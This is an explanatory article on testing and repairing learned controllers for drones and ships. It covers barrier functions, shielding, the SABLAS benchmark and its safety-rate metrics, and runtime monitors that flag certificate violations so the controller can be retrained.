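# How the safety of learned controllers is tested on drone, ship and other control benchmarks

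## Learned controllers, unsafe states and proofs of safety

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that steers a vehicle or machine using behaviour it acquired through training instead of rules written by a programmer. Researchers have built such controllers for robot arms, walking robots, cars and drones. A common training method is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for useful results and shifts towards the actions that earn more. This works for machines whose motion is too complicated for classical design methods. However, nobody can read the network's inner workings, so its behaviour in an unfamiliar situation is hard to predict.

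A high reward does not show that a learned controller is safe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained without protection in a small grid world with lava tiles reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training. Researchers therefore measure safety separately, mostly in simulation, on standard tasks called benchmarks.

### The control loop

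A drone's state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as three coordinates, three velocities and two angles of tilt. Several times a second, the controller reads the state and chooses an action, such as more thrust or a faster roll to the left. The drone's physics then turns the current state and the action into a new state, and the loop repeats. Engineers call the rule that produces the new state the dynamics. They write x for the state, u for the action, f for the dynamics and π for the controller, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy. In this notation, the controller chooses u = π(x), and the state changes at the rate dx/dt = f(x, u).

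A safety test also needs two sets of states. The starting set, X₀, contains the states from which the drone may set off. The unsafe set, X_u, contains the states that count as failures, such as those in which the drone overlaps another drone or a building. A run, also called a rollout, episode or trajectory, is one execution of the controller from a starting state to the end of the test.

The safety property then reads as follows, in the form that Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, give it: from every starting state in X₀, the system never enters X_u. One collision is enough to refute this. As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, any violation of a safety property shows up in a finite stretch of behaviour, so a test can catch it. (The claim that a drone will eventually arrive is different, because after any finite wait it might still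 be on its way.)

No number of successful runs can prove the property, because there are infinitely many starting states and a run that ended after two minutes gives no information about the third minute. A grid with ten values for each of eight state variables already requires 100 million runs, and it leaves the states between grid points untested. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) note in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* that the number of simulations needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

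Some papers claim a weaker form of safety than this. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts the field's safety claims into three levels. At the strongest level, the system satisfies its constraints at every time step, whatever happens. At the second, it satisfies them with at least a stated probability. At the weakest, training only discourages violations, typically with a penalty. A percentage from a benchmark can at most estimate the kind of probability used at the second level, and only for starting states drawn the way the benchmark draws them.

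### With and without the equations

What a researcher can prove depends on what they know about f. In the white-box setting, they know the equations and can reason about whole regions of states at once. Reachability analysis, for example, computes a set containing every state that the system could reach. In the black-box setting, they can run the system and observe it but do not know the equations.

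In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) work in the black-box setting, where the possible states, possible actions and unsafe set are known, but the dynamics can only be executed. Their experiments run the dynamics in a simulator, but the method doesn't use the simulator's equations, so it could in principle be applied to a machine that nobody has modelled well. In a 2021 survey of black-box testing, Corso, Lee, Kochenderfer and others explain that such testing is useful because systems are often too complex for formal verification and real-world tests can be too dangerous during development. Testers instead use simulations to search for disturbances that make the system fail, find the most likely failure, or estimate how often it fails.

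A safety proof derived from equations may not hold for the physical machine, because the equations may not describe it accurately. Brunke and colleagues point out that a robot's builders may not know something as basic as how the mass of its payload is distributed.

### Barrier functions

Some states satisfy every constraint even though no action can prevent a later violation (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, 2026). Yu and colleagues give the example of a car driven at a wall at high speed, where anyone can predict the crash before it happens. Proving safety therefore requires finding a region that contains all the starting states, contains no unsafe ones, and is forward invariant, meaning that the system cannot leave it once inside.

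A barrier function marks out such a region. It assigns a number B(x) to every state, and the region consists of the states where that number is zero or more. Yu and colleagues require three things of it:

- Initial condition: B(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X₀. Every run starts inside the region.
- Safety condition: B(x) < 0 for every x in X_u. No unsafe state lies inside the region.
- Non-decreasing condition: dB/dt + B(x) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0. Here dB/dt is the rate at which B changes as the controlled system moves.

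The name of the non-decreasing condition is a little misleading, since B can decrease. The condition limits how fast B falls, and that rate can never exceed the current value of B. The closer B comes to zero, the more slowly it can fall, and at zero it cannot fall at all. So a run that starts inside the region stays there, and because the region contains no unsafe state, the run is safe for all time. The papers by Dawson and colleagues and by Kranzlmüller and colleagues put the safe states where the function is zero or negative, which reverses the inequalities but leaves the idea unchanged.

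A car driving straight at a wall is an example small enough to check by hand. The state is the distance x to the wall in metres, and the controller sets the speed u in metres per second directly, so x changes at the rate −u. The car starts between 10 and 50 metres away, and any distance below 1 metre is unsafe. The controller follows the rule u = (x − 1)/2, so the car drives at 5 metres per second when the wall is 11 metres away and slows as it gets closer. A candidate barrier function is B(x) = x − 1.

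B lies between 9 and 49 at the starting states, so the initial condition holds. B is negative when the car is nearer than 1 metre, so the safety condition holds. B changes at the same rate as x, which is −(x − 1)/2. Adding B(x) = x − 1 to that rate gives (x − 1)/2, which is never negative at 1 metre or beyond, so the non-decreasing condition also holds. Together, the three conditions prove without a test run that the car never comes nearer than 1 metre, no matter how long it drives.

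If the controller instead holds 5 metres per second all the way, the sum dB/dt + B(x) becomes −5 + (x − 1), which turns negative once the car is nearer than 6 metres. The car enters the unsafe set one second later. But a controller can break this condition and still be safe. For example, a third controller might hold 5 metres per second down to 3 metres and then brake to a halt at 2. It breaks the condition on the way but never enters the unsafe set, so proving that it is safe would take a different function from B(x) = x − 1. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) describes barrier functions as offering "a sufficient condition" for safety. This means that finding one proves a controller safe, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is unsafe.

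Barrier functions are one kind of certificate, a mathematical object that, when valid, proves a property of a controlled system. A Lyapunov function is the certificate for reaching a goal. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every run, like the energy of a pendulum that friction brings to rest. Tasks that require both reaching a goal and avoiding unsafe states, such as flying a delivery drone between other drones or steering a ship through traffic, need both a Lyapunov function and a barrier function.

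### Why a learned certificate can be wrong

Guessing B by hand worked for the car, but for a drone with eight state variables it takes a good deal of intuition and luck. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to serve as B, often at the same time as the controller. They sample many states, measure how far each condition fails at each one, average the failures into a number called the loss, and adjust both networks to make the loss as small as they can.

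However, the conditions have to hold at every state in question, and the loss is computed only at the sampled states. Suppose that training for the car drew 100 states at random between 1 and 50 metres. There is a better than one in three chance that none of them fell within the last half metre before the unsafe set. In that case, a network could follow the good rule everywhere beyond 1.5 metres, drive at 1 metre per second from 1.4 metres inwards, and still have zero loss. At 1.4 metres the sum in the non-decreasing condition is −1 + 0.4, which is negative, and the car enters the unsafe set 0.4 seconds later. Dawson and colleagues therefore treat zero loss only as statistical evidence that a certificate is valid. The gaps between samples widen quickly as the number of state variables grows. In a worked example, they train on 10,000 states of a pendulum, which has two state variables. That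 is enough for a grid of 100 values by 100. With eight variables, 10,000 states would be enough for only about three values of each.

Researchers who have the equations can close the gaps. They usually pass the trained function to a verifier, which either proves the conditions or returns a state that violates one, and training resumes with that state added. Kranzlmüller and colleagues instead compute the loss over whole sets of states, using conservative bounds, so a loss of zero proves the conditions. Neither method works in the black-box setting, because the non-decreasing condition involves dB/dt, which depends on the unknown dynamics. The other two conditions involve only B and known sets of states. Yu and colleagues estimate dB/dt from successive observations, as the change in B divided by the time between them, so they can check the non-decreasing condition only at states that some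 run has visited.

### Retraining, repair and shielding

When a test reveals collisions, the most obvious response is to train a new controller and a new certificate from scratch, with the failures in mind. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* that this is often too slow for a machine already in service, and that it has to be repeated each time a new unsafe region appears.

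Repair changes the trained networks, or only the certificate, to remove the failures that testing found. Yu and colleagues collect the states at which a run went wrong or broke a barrier condition and train the networks further on them. This is a form of training, but unlike retraining it starts from the existing networks. Lv and colleagues change the certificate only in a box around a new obstacle, and change the controller there only if the new certificate is not enough. They know the dynamics and finish with a verification step. Yu and colleagues do not know the dynamics, and they state that their method gives no guarantee for the repaired controller. It could in principle be worse than the original, though in their experiments it never was.

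Shielding leaves the network unchanged. A monitor checks each proposed action against a model of the surroundings and replaces any that is too dangerous, or gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. To build a shield with an absolute guarantee, designers work backwards from the unsafe states, marking every state from which the surroundings could force a failure whatever the controller does. The shield then blocks every action that could lead to a marked state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests this on a drone that delivers parcels in a grid world while a second drone, modelled as an adversary, tries to collide with it. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward to the shielded one, which never collided, even during training, and learned in a fraction of the time.

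Where some risk is unavoidable, a shield can allow actions whose risk does not exceed a threshold. In a second grid world, with gusts of wind, the drone took a long detour around a building under a shield that allowed no risk. Shields with thresholds of 3% and 5% let it fly between the buildings for a higher reward. The threshold applies to each step separately, so the total risk over a flight can exceed 5% if the drone repeatedly takes small permitted risks.

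A shield will also let a drone fly into a dangerous state if its model marks that state as harmless. Yu and colleagues add that shielding assumes a safe backup controller, which their repair method does not need. Lv and colleagues object to the overhead, because a shield has to step in every time the machine passes the same permanent obstacle. A safety score for a shielded drone measures the network and the shield together, so it does not show how safe the network is alone.

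### What a benchmark fixes

A benchmark fixes the task, the simulator, the starting states (or the way to draw them) and the score so that researchers can compare these methods. If two papers each report a safe drone but use different simulators and definitions of a collision, a reader can't tell which method is better. Repeating the work independently is often hard as well. Schoellig and colleagues counted 182 papers over ten years of invited sessions on learning-based control at the Conference on Decision and Control, and found that 38 of them (20.9%) had released their code. Control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers also tended to test on different problems, so Brunke and colleagues published an open suite of simulated tasks for both groups.

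Schoellig and colleagues want benchmarks to compare controllers not only on task performance but also on safety, robustness, the amount of data and prior knowledge they need, and how well they cope with conditions they did not train on. Few benchmarks measure all of these, and even a safety score depends heavily on how the test is set up. For example, the faulty car controller above, which speeds up in the last 1.4 metres, never fails in five-second runs that start between 10 and 50 metres from the wall, but if the same runs last fifteen seconds, they all end in the unsafe set.

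## A delivery drone and a ship in traffic

*SABLAS* (Qin, Sun and Fan, 2022) proposed a training method of the same name for the black-box setting and introduced two simulated tasks that later researchers have reused. In one, a drone delivers parcels in a city where 1,024 other drones are flying. In the other, a ship sails through a valley with 32 other ships.

### The drone

The drone's state consists of three coordinates, three velocities and two tilt angles. Its equations of motion come from *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Each coordinate changes at the rate given by the matching velocity. Each horizontal velocity changes at the rate g tan θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the tilt in that direction, so a drone tilted by 10 degrees gains about 1.7 metres per second every second. The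 controller directly sets the vertical acceleration and how fast each tilt angle changes.

The 2021 description of the first two inputs fits the eight-variable state better than the SABLAS paper's, which calls them angular accelerations. Angular accelerations would require two more state variables, for the speeds at which the drone is tilting. The equations omit air resistance, so a drone held at a constant tilt accelerates forever instead of settling at a top speed as a real one would. They also omit wind and any delay in the motors' response.

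At the start of each run, the simulator gives every drone a random starting position and a random sequence of goals. A planning program then computes a reference path for the controlled drone that joins its goals and avoids the buildings but ignores the other drones. A simple controller, called the nominal controller, follows this path and also ignores the other drones. The learned controller has to leave the path when another drone is in the way and return to it afterwards.

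The learned controller takes as input the drone's own state and the states of the eight nearest drones. The order of the neighbours should not affect the action, so the network passes each neighbour's state through the same weights and keeps only the largest value of each resulting feature across the neighbours. This design comes from the 2021 paper and works with any number of neighbours.

The controller receives data on only the eight nearest drones, which are under 1% of the traffic. Because they are chosen by distance alone, a fast drone coming from farther away does not appear in the inputs until it is one of the closest eight. The paper doesn't list buildings among the inputs either, so a drone that swerves off its path may have no information about the walls beside it.

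### The ship

The ship moves in two dimensions and has six state variables: two coordinates, the heading, the forward speed, the sideways speed and the rate of turn. Qin and colleagues used fewer ships than drones because ships are large, slow to manoeuvre and unable to pass over or under one another. The starts, goals, reference path, nominal controller and eight observed neighbours work as they do for the drone. The published code, MIT-REALM's *Safe Control for Black-box Dynamical Systems via Neural Barrier Certificates*, trains the ship in random environments and includes a separate test in a river.

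The ship's equations come from T. I. Fossen's 2000 survey of ship control. The SABLAS paper does not name the control inputs. *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (2023) uses a ship from the same section of the survey, with thrust and rudder angle as its inputs. In its simplified version of the equations, thrust sets the forward acceleration, while the rudder angle sets how quickly the rate of turn changes and adds a slight sideways push. When the rudder returns to the centre, the ship keeps turning at the same rate until the rudder is turned to the other side. A controller for such a ship has to start an evasive turn early and plan how to end it.

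### Traffic that does not react

Both tasks have two modes. In the static mode, the other vehicles stay at their starting positions. In the moving mode, they follow pre-planned routes from goal to goal and never change course to avoid the controlled vehicle. Qin and colleagues call the other vehicles non-player characters, a term from video games.

This makes the tests repeatable, but it's hard to say whether it makes them easier or harder than real traffic. A human captain who sees a ship approaching may give way, which makes a collision less likely, but two vehicles that both react can also dodge to the same side. In the 2021 experiments by Qin, Zhang and colleagues, every drone ran the learned controller, so all of them could take evasive action. In a simulated maze with 1,024 drones, they were safe 97.4% of the time on average, and 99.6% when a further program corrected risky actions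 during the flight. Those figures are for cooperating drones, whereas the SABLAS task tests one drone among others that ignore it.

### Measuring safe time

The safety score begins with the time-based safety rate, which Qin and colleagues call the absolute safety rate:

α = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ 1[x(t) ∉ X_u] dt

T is the length of the run, x(t) is the state at time t, and X_u is the unsafe set. The bracketed expression equals 1 while the system is outside X_u and 0 while it is inside, so the integral is the total safe time, and dividing it by T gives the fraction of the run that was safe. Yu and colleagues recorded the state every 0.1 seconds in the runs they later monitored, taking 1,200 readings per run for the drone and 2,000 for the ship. A drone run therefore lasted two minutes, and an α of 0.99 means that the drone spent 1.2 seconds of it in collision.

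The integral covers the whole run, including the time after a collision. A simulated drone that hits another for a tenth of a second and flies on loses only that tenth of a second, although a real one might have fallen. The score also depends on the distance at which two vehicles count as colliding, which the SABLAS paper does not give. In the 2021 paper, two vehicles count as colliding when they are closer than the diagonal of the box that encloses one of them.

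Qin and colleagues report a second quantity, the relative safety rate, which compares the tested controller with a reference controller:

β = (α₁ − α₂) / (1 − α₂)

The tested controller's time-based safety rate is α₁, and the reference controller's is α₂. In these tasks the reference is the nominal controller, which ignores the traffic and flies or sails straight through it. β is the fraction of the reference controller's unsafe time that the tested controller removes. It is 1 if the tested controller was never in the unsafe set and 0 if it was no safer than the nominal controller.

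| Reference controller, α₂ | Tested controller, α₁ | Relative safety rate, β | Unsafe time left in a two-minute run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 1.2 seconds |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.12 seconds |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | −1 | 2.4 seconds |

The tested controller removes 0.09 of a possible 0.10 of unsafe time in the first row, and 0.009 of a possible 0.01 in the second. β is 0.9 in both rows, although the first leaves ten times as much unsafe time. In the third row, β is negative because the tested controller is less safe than the reference. If the reference controller never collides, β is undefined because its denominator is zero.

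The relative rate is useful for comparing methods on the same task. It keeps a method from scoring well just because the setting is easy, such as a nearly empty sky in which even the nominal controller has an α of 0.99. However, working out how often the drone collides requires both β and α₂, and α₂ depends on traffic density.

### Reaching the goal

In static traffic, a drone that starts clear of the others and hovers in place has a perfect safety score but never makes its delivery. (In moving traffic, even hovering is risky because another drone's route may pass through the same point.) The nominal controller has the opposite fault. It follows its path to the goal and has a β of exactly 0.

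For this reason Qin and colleagues also report the task completion rate, the share of runs in which the vehicle reaches its goal before time runs out. A controller that brakes whenever another vehicle comes near will score well on safety and badly on completion. A third measure, the tracking error, is the squared difference between the actual state and the reference path, averaged over the run. An error of zero isn't the ideal, because the reference path may lead straight through another vehicle. The tracking error is also hard to interpret alone, because the formula adds differences in position, speed and angle, which have different units.

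### How SABLAS trains the two networks

SABLAS trains the controller and a barrier function B together. Its loss is the sum of the violations of the three barrier conditions at sampled states and the squared difference between the learned and nominal controllers' actions. The squared difference trains the controller to move the vehicle towards its goal, and a constant sets its weight relative to the safety terms.

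Training uses a list of numbers called the gradient to change each of a network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Of the three barrier conditions, only the non-decreasing condition involves the controller, because the action affects how B changes over the next instant. To calculate how a slightly different action would have changed B, the training program needs the derivatives of the dynamics, which a black box doesn't provide because it returns only the next state.

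One possible workaround is to compute the change in B from the real next state. The loss is then accurate, but no gradient reaches the controller. Training would change only B, and there might be no safe controller to match it. Another is to fit an approximate model to sampled data and use the next state it predicts. This lets a gradient reach the controller, but the loss is wrong wherever the model is wrong.

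SABLAS gets the value from the real system and the gradient from the model. It computes the next state as

x̄ = x_model + [x_real − x_model]

The two copies of x_model cancel, so x̄ equals the real next state and the loss is accurate. But when the program computes the gradient, it treats the square bracket as a constant, so the gradient passes through the first x_model to the controller. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has a built-in function for treating a term as a constant in this way.

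The car driving at a wall, from the previous section, shows why this helps. Suppose the car is 3 metres from the wall. The barrier function B(x) = x − 1 then equals 2, so the non-decreasing condition lets B fall by at most 2 per second. In the fitted model the car moves at the commanded speed u, but the real car moves 10% faster. A loss computed from the model alone would be zero at a commanded speed of 2 metres per second, so training could stop there, even though the real car would be moving at 2.2 metres per second and breaking the condition. SABLAS computes the loss from the real next state, so the loss at the same command is 0.2, and the gradient from the model still points towards a lower speed. Training continues until the command falls to about 1.82 metres per second, where the real car satisfies the condition.

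The gradient in this example is slightly too small because the model underestimates how strongly the command affects the car. This hardly matters as long as the gradient has the right sign. If the model predicted that the car would slow down when it actually speeds up, each training step would make the controller worse.

Qin and colleagues prove that the loss approaches its true value as the time between two observed states shrinks to zero. They warn that such short intervals could cause problems on a physical robot, where sensor noise may be larger than the small change between two states. For instance, if position readings taken 0.1 seconds apart can each be wrong by a centimetre, the speed calculated from them can be wrong by 20 centimetres per second. They suggest filtering the measurements, and add that moderate noise might even make the controller more robust.

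### The 2022 experiment

Qin and colleagues fitted a linear model to 10,000 sampled states for the drone and a small neural network to 100,000 sampled states for the ship. Training then took 2,000 rounds and used a million states in total. Each round included one run of the current controller and 100 gradient steps.

The SABLAS paper compares its method with three safe reinforcement learning methods, which it describes as the state of the art for black-box systems at the time. In all three, the controller receives both a reward and a cost, and training aims to maximise the reward while keeping the expected cost within a limit. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) builds the limit into each update of the controller. PPO-Safe and TRPO-Safe add a penalty to two general-purpose learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and adjust its weight during training according to how far the cost exceeds the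 limit. The reward at each step was the negative of the distance to the goal. The cost was 1 inside the unsafe set and 0 outside it, and the limit was zero. These methods trained on 10 million time steps, ten times as many as SABLAS.

Qin and colleagues trained all four methods among static vehicles only, then tested them in both static and moving traffic, with 50 random runs for each method. Only SABLAS had both a high relative safety rate and a high task completion rate, each close to 1 when averaged over the two tasks. The other three methods improved one rate by lowering the other. With TRPO-Safe, for example, the drone or ship tended to brake when it was about to hit something, which made it less likely to reach its goal in time. SABLAS steered between the other vehicles without slowing down much, and its tracking error stayed fairly low.

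The large difference in training data comes from more than the barrier function, because SABLAS also had a nominal controller to imitate that could already reach the goal. In the 2021 experiments, the reinforcement learning methods received the action of a similar goal-seeking controller as one of their inputs. The SABLAS paper mentions no such help for CPO, PPO-Safe and TRPO-Safe, so they may have had to learn to control the drone and ship from the reward alone. The comparison is also from 2022, so it does not show how SABLAS would perform against newer methods.

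The results in moving traffic are more surprising than those in static traffic, because the networks trained only with neighbours that stood still. The controllers still did well, which suggests that reacting to positions is often enough. How often it is enough must depend on the traffic's speed, which the paper does not give.

Qin and colleagues also tested how a poor fitted model affects safety. They measured the model's error as the average difference between the real and predicted rates of change, divided by the average real rate. The error was always below 0.2 in the main experiments, but they then varied it for the drone in static traffic, and the safety rate stayed high even when the error was large. The safety rate was lower when they computed the loss from the fitted model alone, as expected from the car example.

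This test covers errors in the model that supplies the gradient, but not the sim-to-real gap (the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on the physical machine), because the "real" next states in both training and testing came from the same simulator. SABLAS could in principle take these states from a physical drone, but collecting a million of them at one every 0.1 seconds would take about 28 hours of flying, and an untrained network would control the early flights. The method also needs states from inside the unsafe set to train B, and a physical drone would have to collide to supply them.

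### Why a low loss was not a proof

The paper's introduction presents SABLAS as a way to get the guarantees of a barrier function without an accurate model, provided that training converges. But in the limitations section, Qin and colleagues write that even if all the safety terms of the loss reach zero, the barrier conditions may still fail occasionally in testing, at states that training did not sample.

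The 2021 paper partly addresses this with a statistical bound on the probability that the conditions fail during a new run. The bound holds only if new runs come from the same distribution as the training runs, and Qin and colleagues say they do not know how to derive one when the distributions differ. They trained in static traffic and also tested in moving traffic, so the bound does not cover that test, and the test runs are the only evidence of safety there. They considered using a verifier, but judged in 2022 that this would take too long for large networks.

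Yu and colleagues later tested a drone controller trained with SABLAS, before repairing it, and measured a time-based safety rate of 93.99%, which means about seven seconds in collision during a two-minute run. The ship's controller was close to 100%. The drone's figure is hard to reconcile with a relative safety rate near 1. Because β can never exceed α₁, a controller that is safe 93.99% of the time has a β of at most 0.94, and reaches that only if the nominal drone is in collision for the entire run. If the nominal drone were in collision 20% of the time, β would be about 0.7. The two results may come from differently trained controllers, since Yu and colleagues mention 10,000 state samples for theirs, compared with a million in 2022.

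The scores in the SABLAS paper don't show whether the controller's commands exceed what the motors or rudder can deliver. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, checked this on a simpler task, in which the controller sets the acceleration of a moving point. They report that SABLAS had a safety rate of 98.49% and reached the goal in 89% of 100 runs, but stayed within the input limits throughout a run only 53.38% of the time. The 53.38% can't be a share of exactly 100 runs, so it must measure something else. They attribute this to the training loss, in which safety and input limits are penalties that compete with reaching the goal. Their own method treats the input limits as fixed bounds on every action. It scored 100% on both safety and input limits, but reached the goal in only 71% of runs.

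## Repairing the drone and ship controllers from monitored runs

The drone controller that Yu and colleagues measured at 93.99% came with a barrier function, also a network, that was meant to rule out collisions. Collisions happened anyway, so both networks had to contain errors, but no verifier could locate them without the drone's equations. Yu and colleagues instead look for the errors by monitoring runs. A program called the monitor flags states at which something went wrong, and a second program, the learner, trains the networks further on those states. The loop is meant to repeat until the monitor finds nothing more to flag.

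Yu and colleagues give two reasons for monitoring the certificate as well as collisions. First, the mistake that causes a collision may happen several seconds earlier, in a state that a collision monitor never flags. Second, no finite run can show that a drone will never reach its goal, but if the Lyapunov function rises on the way there, the run does show that the proof of arrival fails.

### CertPM: checking each observed state

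The first monitor is CertPM, short for certificate policy monitor. It flags a state x in any of these cases:

- x is in the unsafe set.
- x is a starting state and B(x) < 0.
- B(x) < 0 at any other state.
- B(x) ≥ 0, but the estimated value of dB/dt + B(x) is negative.

The paper treats a negative B as a breach of the barrier function's safety condition, which is slightly misleading because that condition requires B to be negative at unsafe states and doesn't restrict it at safe ones. A negative B at a safe state means the run has left the region that was supposed to contain it, which could not happen with a valid barrier function.

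CertPM estimates dB/dt from successive readings, so it can check each reading only after the next one arrives. For the car from the first section, 3 metres from the wall and following the good rule, B falls at exactly 1 per second. Two readings 0.1 seconds apart give an estimate of 0.975 per second. Yu and colleagues state a bound on this error that shrinks in proportion to the time between readings. However, the bound also depends on how fast the dynamics can change, which is unknown in the black-box setting, so the monitor can't determine the size of its error.

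Traffic may add another error. The barrier function B takes the eight nearest vehicles as input, so its value could jump between two readings when one vehicle replaces another in that group, even if the drone moves smoothly. A drop of 0.2 in a tenth of a second would look like a fall of 2 per second.

For a Lyapunov function V, CertPM flags any goal state where V is not zero, any state where V is negative, and any state away from the goal where V has not fallen by the next reading.

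### PredPM: estimating the time to a violation

At each new state, PredPM, the predictive policy monitor, estimates how soon the system could enter the unsafe set (v_U), how soon B could become negative (v_S), and how soon the non-decreasing condition could fail (v_N). Without access to the true dynamics, it approximates the system as a point that starts with the current velocity and can accelerate up to a fixed limit. It then uses gradient descent to search for the accelerations that would lead to each of these events soonest.

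This gives the shortest possible time to an unsafe state, even if the controller is about to do something very different. Suppose the car is 11 metres from the wall, driving at 5 metres per second, and any distance below 1 metre is unsafe. At constant speed it would be unsafe in 2 seconds. If it can accelerate by 2 metres per second every second, the shortest time is about 1.5 seconds, and PredPM would report that figure even if the car were about to brake. The user also has to supply the acceleration limit, so PredPM requires slightly more knowledge of the machine than CertPM.

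The user sets a threshold for each of the three times, and here the paper contradicts itself. Its introduction has PredPM issue a warning when a time is below the threshold, while the formal definition has it warn when a time is above. A remark in the appendix, that increasing the threshold for v_N makes the monitor less sensitive, fits "above", but most of the evidence fits "below". Yu and colleagues recommend positive thresholds for getting warnings in advance, and they note that PredPM with all thresholds at zero is equivalent to CertPM. In the drone experiment, CertPM found 548 violations. Raising the first two thresholds from 0 to 2 increased the number to 1,000, and lowering only the third from 0 to −1 reduced it to 146. A rule that flagged times above the threshold should have had the opposite effect. (Negative times apparently mean that a violation has already begun, and measure how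 long it would take to get out of it.)

In the example runs that Yu and colleagues plot for the drone and the ship, v_S turned negative before v_U did, so the barrier function indicated danger before the system entered the unsafe set. They therefore suggest using PredPM during operation, but they don't report how many collisions it predicted or how many of its warnings were false alarms.

In *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, an overlapping team (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024) did evaluate the warnings of a different black-box monitor. This monitor fits a polynomial to the last few observed states and extends it to forecast where the machine is heading, instead of the worst it could do. On a one-tenth-scale racing car and a model of an F-16 fighter jet, it predicted violations better than the common method of assuming that a vehicle keeps its current velocity.

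### From flagged states to training data

One round of repair has four steps:

1. Draw a number of starting states at random and run the controller from each.
2. Pass every observed state to the monitor and store the ones it flags.
3. Sort the flagged states into three lists: starting states, unsafe states, and states where B(x) ≥ 0.
4. Train the networks further on these lists.

The loss in the last step has one term for each barrier condition:

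L = mean of max(−B, 0) over the starting states
 + mean of max(B, 0) over the unsafe states
 + mean of max(−dB/dt − B, 0) over the states where B ≥ 0

The first term raises B at starting states where it is negative, and the second lowers B at unsafe states where it is positive. The third penalises B for falling too fast, and training can reduce this penalty by changing either B or the controller's actions. If only the certificate B needs repair, training adjusts B and keeps the controller's weights fixed.

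A flagged state that is safe, is not a starting state and has a negative B belongs to none of the three lists, so it has no effect on training. However, whenever B falls from zero or more to below zero between two readings 0.1 seconds apart, the earlier reading breaks the estimated non-decreasing condition and so goes into the third list. The earlier reading is the more useful of the two because it comes before the run left the region.

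It may matter more that nothing in the repair loss keeps the drone heading for its destination. SABLAS also trained its controller to imitate a goal-seeking one, but the repair loss has no such term. The prototype extends the SABLAS code, which may still include the term. The algorithm also doesn't take the original training data as input. If the learner trains on the flagged states alone, then among unsafe states, the loss pushes B down only at those the monitored runs visited.

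### The drone results

For the drone, Yu and colleagues monitored 1,000 runs with 1,200 observations each, retrained both networks, and averaged the scores over 50 further runs. They repeated this with a simple monitor that flags only collisions, with CertPM, and with PredPM at three settings. The numbers in brackets are the thresholds for v_U, v_S and v_N.

| Monitor used for repair | Time-based safety rate | Time with B ≥ 0 | Time the non-decreasing condition holds | Violations found |
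|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting controller) | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% | – |
| Collisions only | 96.61% | – | – | 878 |
| CertPM | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% | 548 |
| PredPM [0, 0, −1] | 99.06% | 100.00% | 90.11% | 146 |
| PredPM [0, 1, −5] | 98.67% | 100.00% | 90.12% | 355 |
| PredPM [2, 2, 0] | 99.09% | 100.00% | 91.67% | 1,000 |

Retraining on collisions alone cut the drone's unsafe time by 44%, while retraining with CertPM cut it by 86%, even though the collision monitor found more violations. Retraining with PredPM worked nearly as well as with CertPM, using only 146 violations. These results support the paper's central idea that states where the certificate fails are more useful for training than collisions are.

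The smaller differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Yu and colleagues conclude that CertPM is slightly better for repairing the controller and PredPM for repairing the barrier function. But the gap in safety between CertPM and the best PredPM setting is 0.04 percentage points, or 2.4 seconds of flight over all 50 test runs. One long collision could account for it, and the table has no margins of error.

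The violation counts are also odd. The starting controller was unsafe 6.01% of the time, so 1.2 million observations should have included about 72,000 unsafe states and far more that broke the non-decreasing condition. The highest count in the table is exactly 1,000, the number of runs, so the monitor may have counted runs or stored at most one state from each. That wouldn't explain why CertPM found fewer violations than the collision monitor, since CertPM also flags every collision. It's hard to tell what the counts measure, and therefore how much data each repair used.

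The table also doesn't report a task completion rate, so a repaired drone that kept clear of the others by flying more cautiously would score well. This is a real possibility because the published loss has no goal-seeking term.

### The strength of the starting controller

Yu and colleagues write that the starting controller was "initialized with" 10,000 state samples, but it is unclear what the samples were used for. Qin and colleagues trained the networks on a million states and used 10,000 to fit the approximate model of the drone's dynamics. If Yu and colleagues mean the samples used to fit that model, they repaired a normally trained SABLAS controller. But if the controller itself was trained on only 10,000 samples, it had a hundredth of the usual data, and some of the improvement might have come from finishing its training.

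The second reading seems more likely, because it would explain why the drone's 93.99% is lower than the original SABLAS results. The appendix also reports a separate test of the networks that Qin and colleagues trained and released, which suggests that the main test used a different controller.

The experiments don't include a comparison with continuing ordinary SABLAS training for as long as the repair took. This would have been useful because the repair used 1.2 million simulated observations, more than the million states in the whole original training. The comparison with the collision-only monitor is a partial substitute. That monitor had the same number of runs to draw on, so CertPM's clear lead over it suggests that the choice of states made a difference. But this comparison doesn't show whether repair beats more ordinary training.

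The appendix test started from a controller that Yu and colleagues hadn't trained themselves, since the public code from MIT-REALM comes with downloadable controllers and barrier functions. That makes the test more important than its place in the paper suggests. Yu and colleagues added a Lyapunov function, which SABLAS lacks, and used CertPM to repair all three networks, with 10,000 monitored runs per round. Over 50 random runs, the repaired controller had a higher safety rate than the original and reached its target in fewer steps on average, so in this test the drone didn't become safer by slowing down. They plot both results but don't state the averages, so the size of the improvement is less clear than in the main test.

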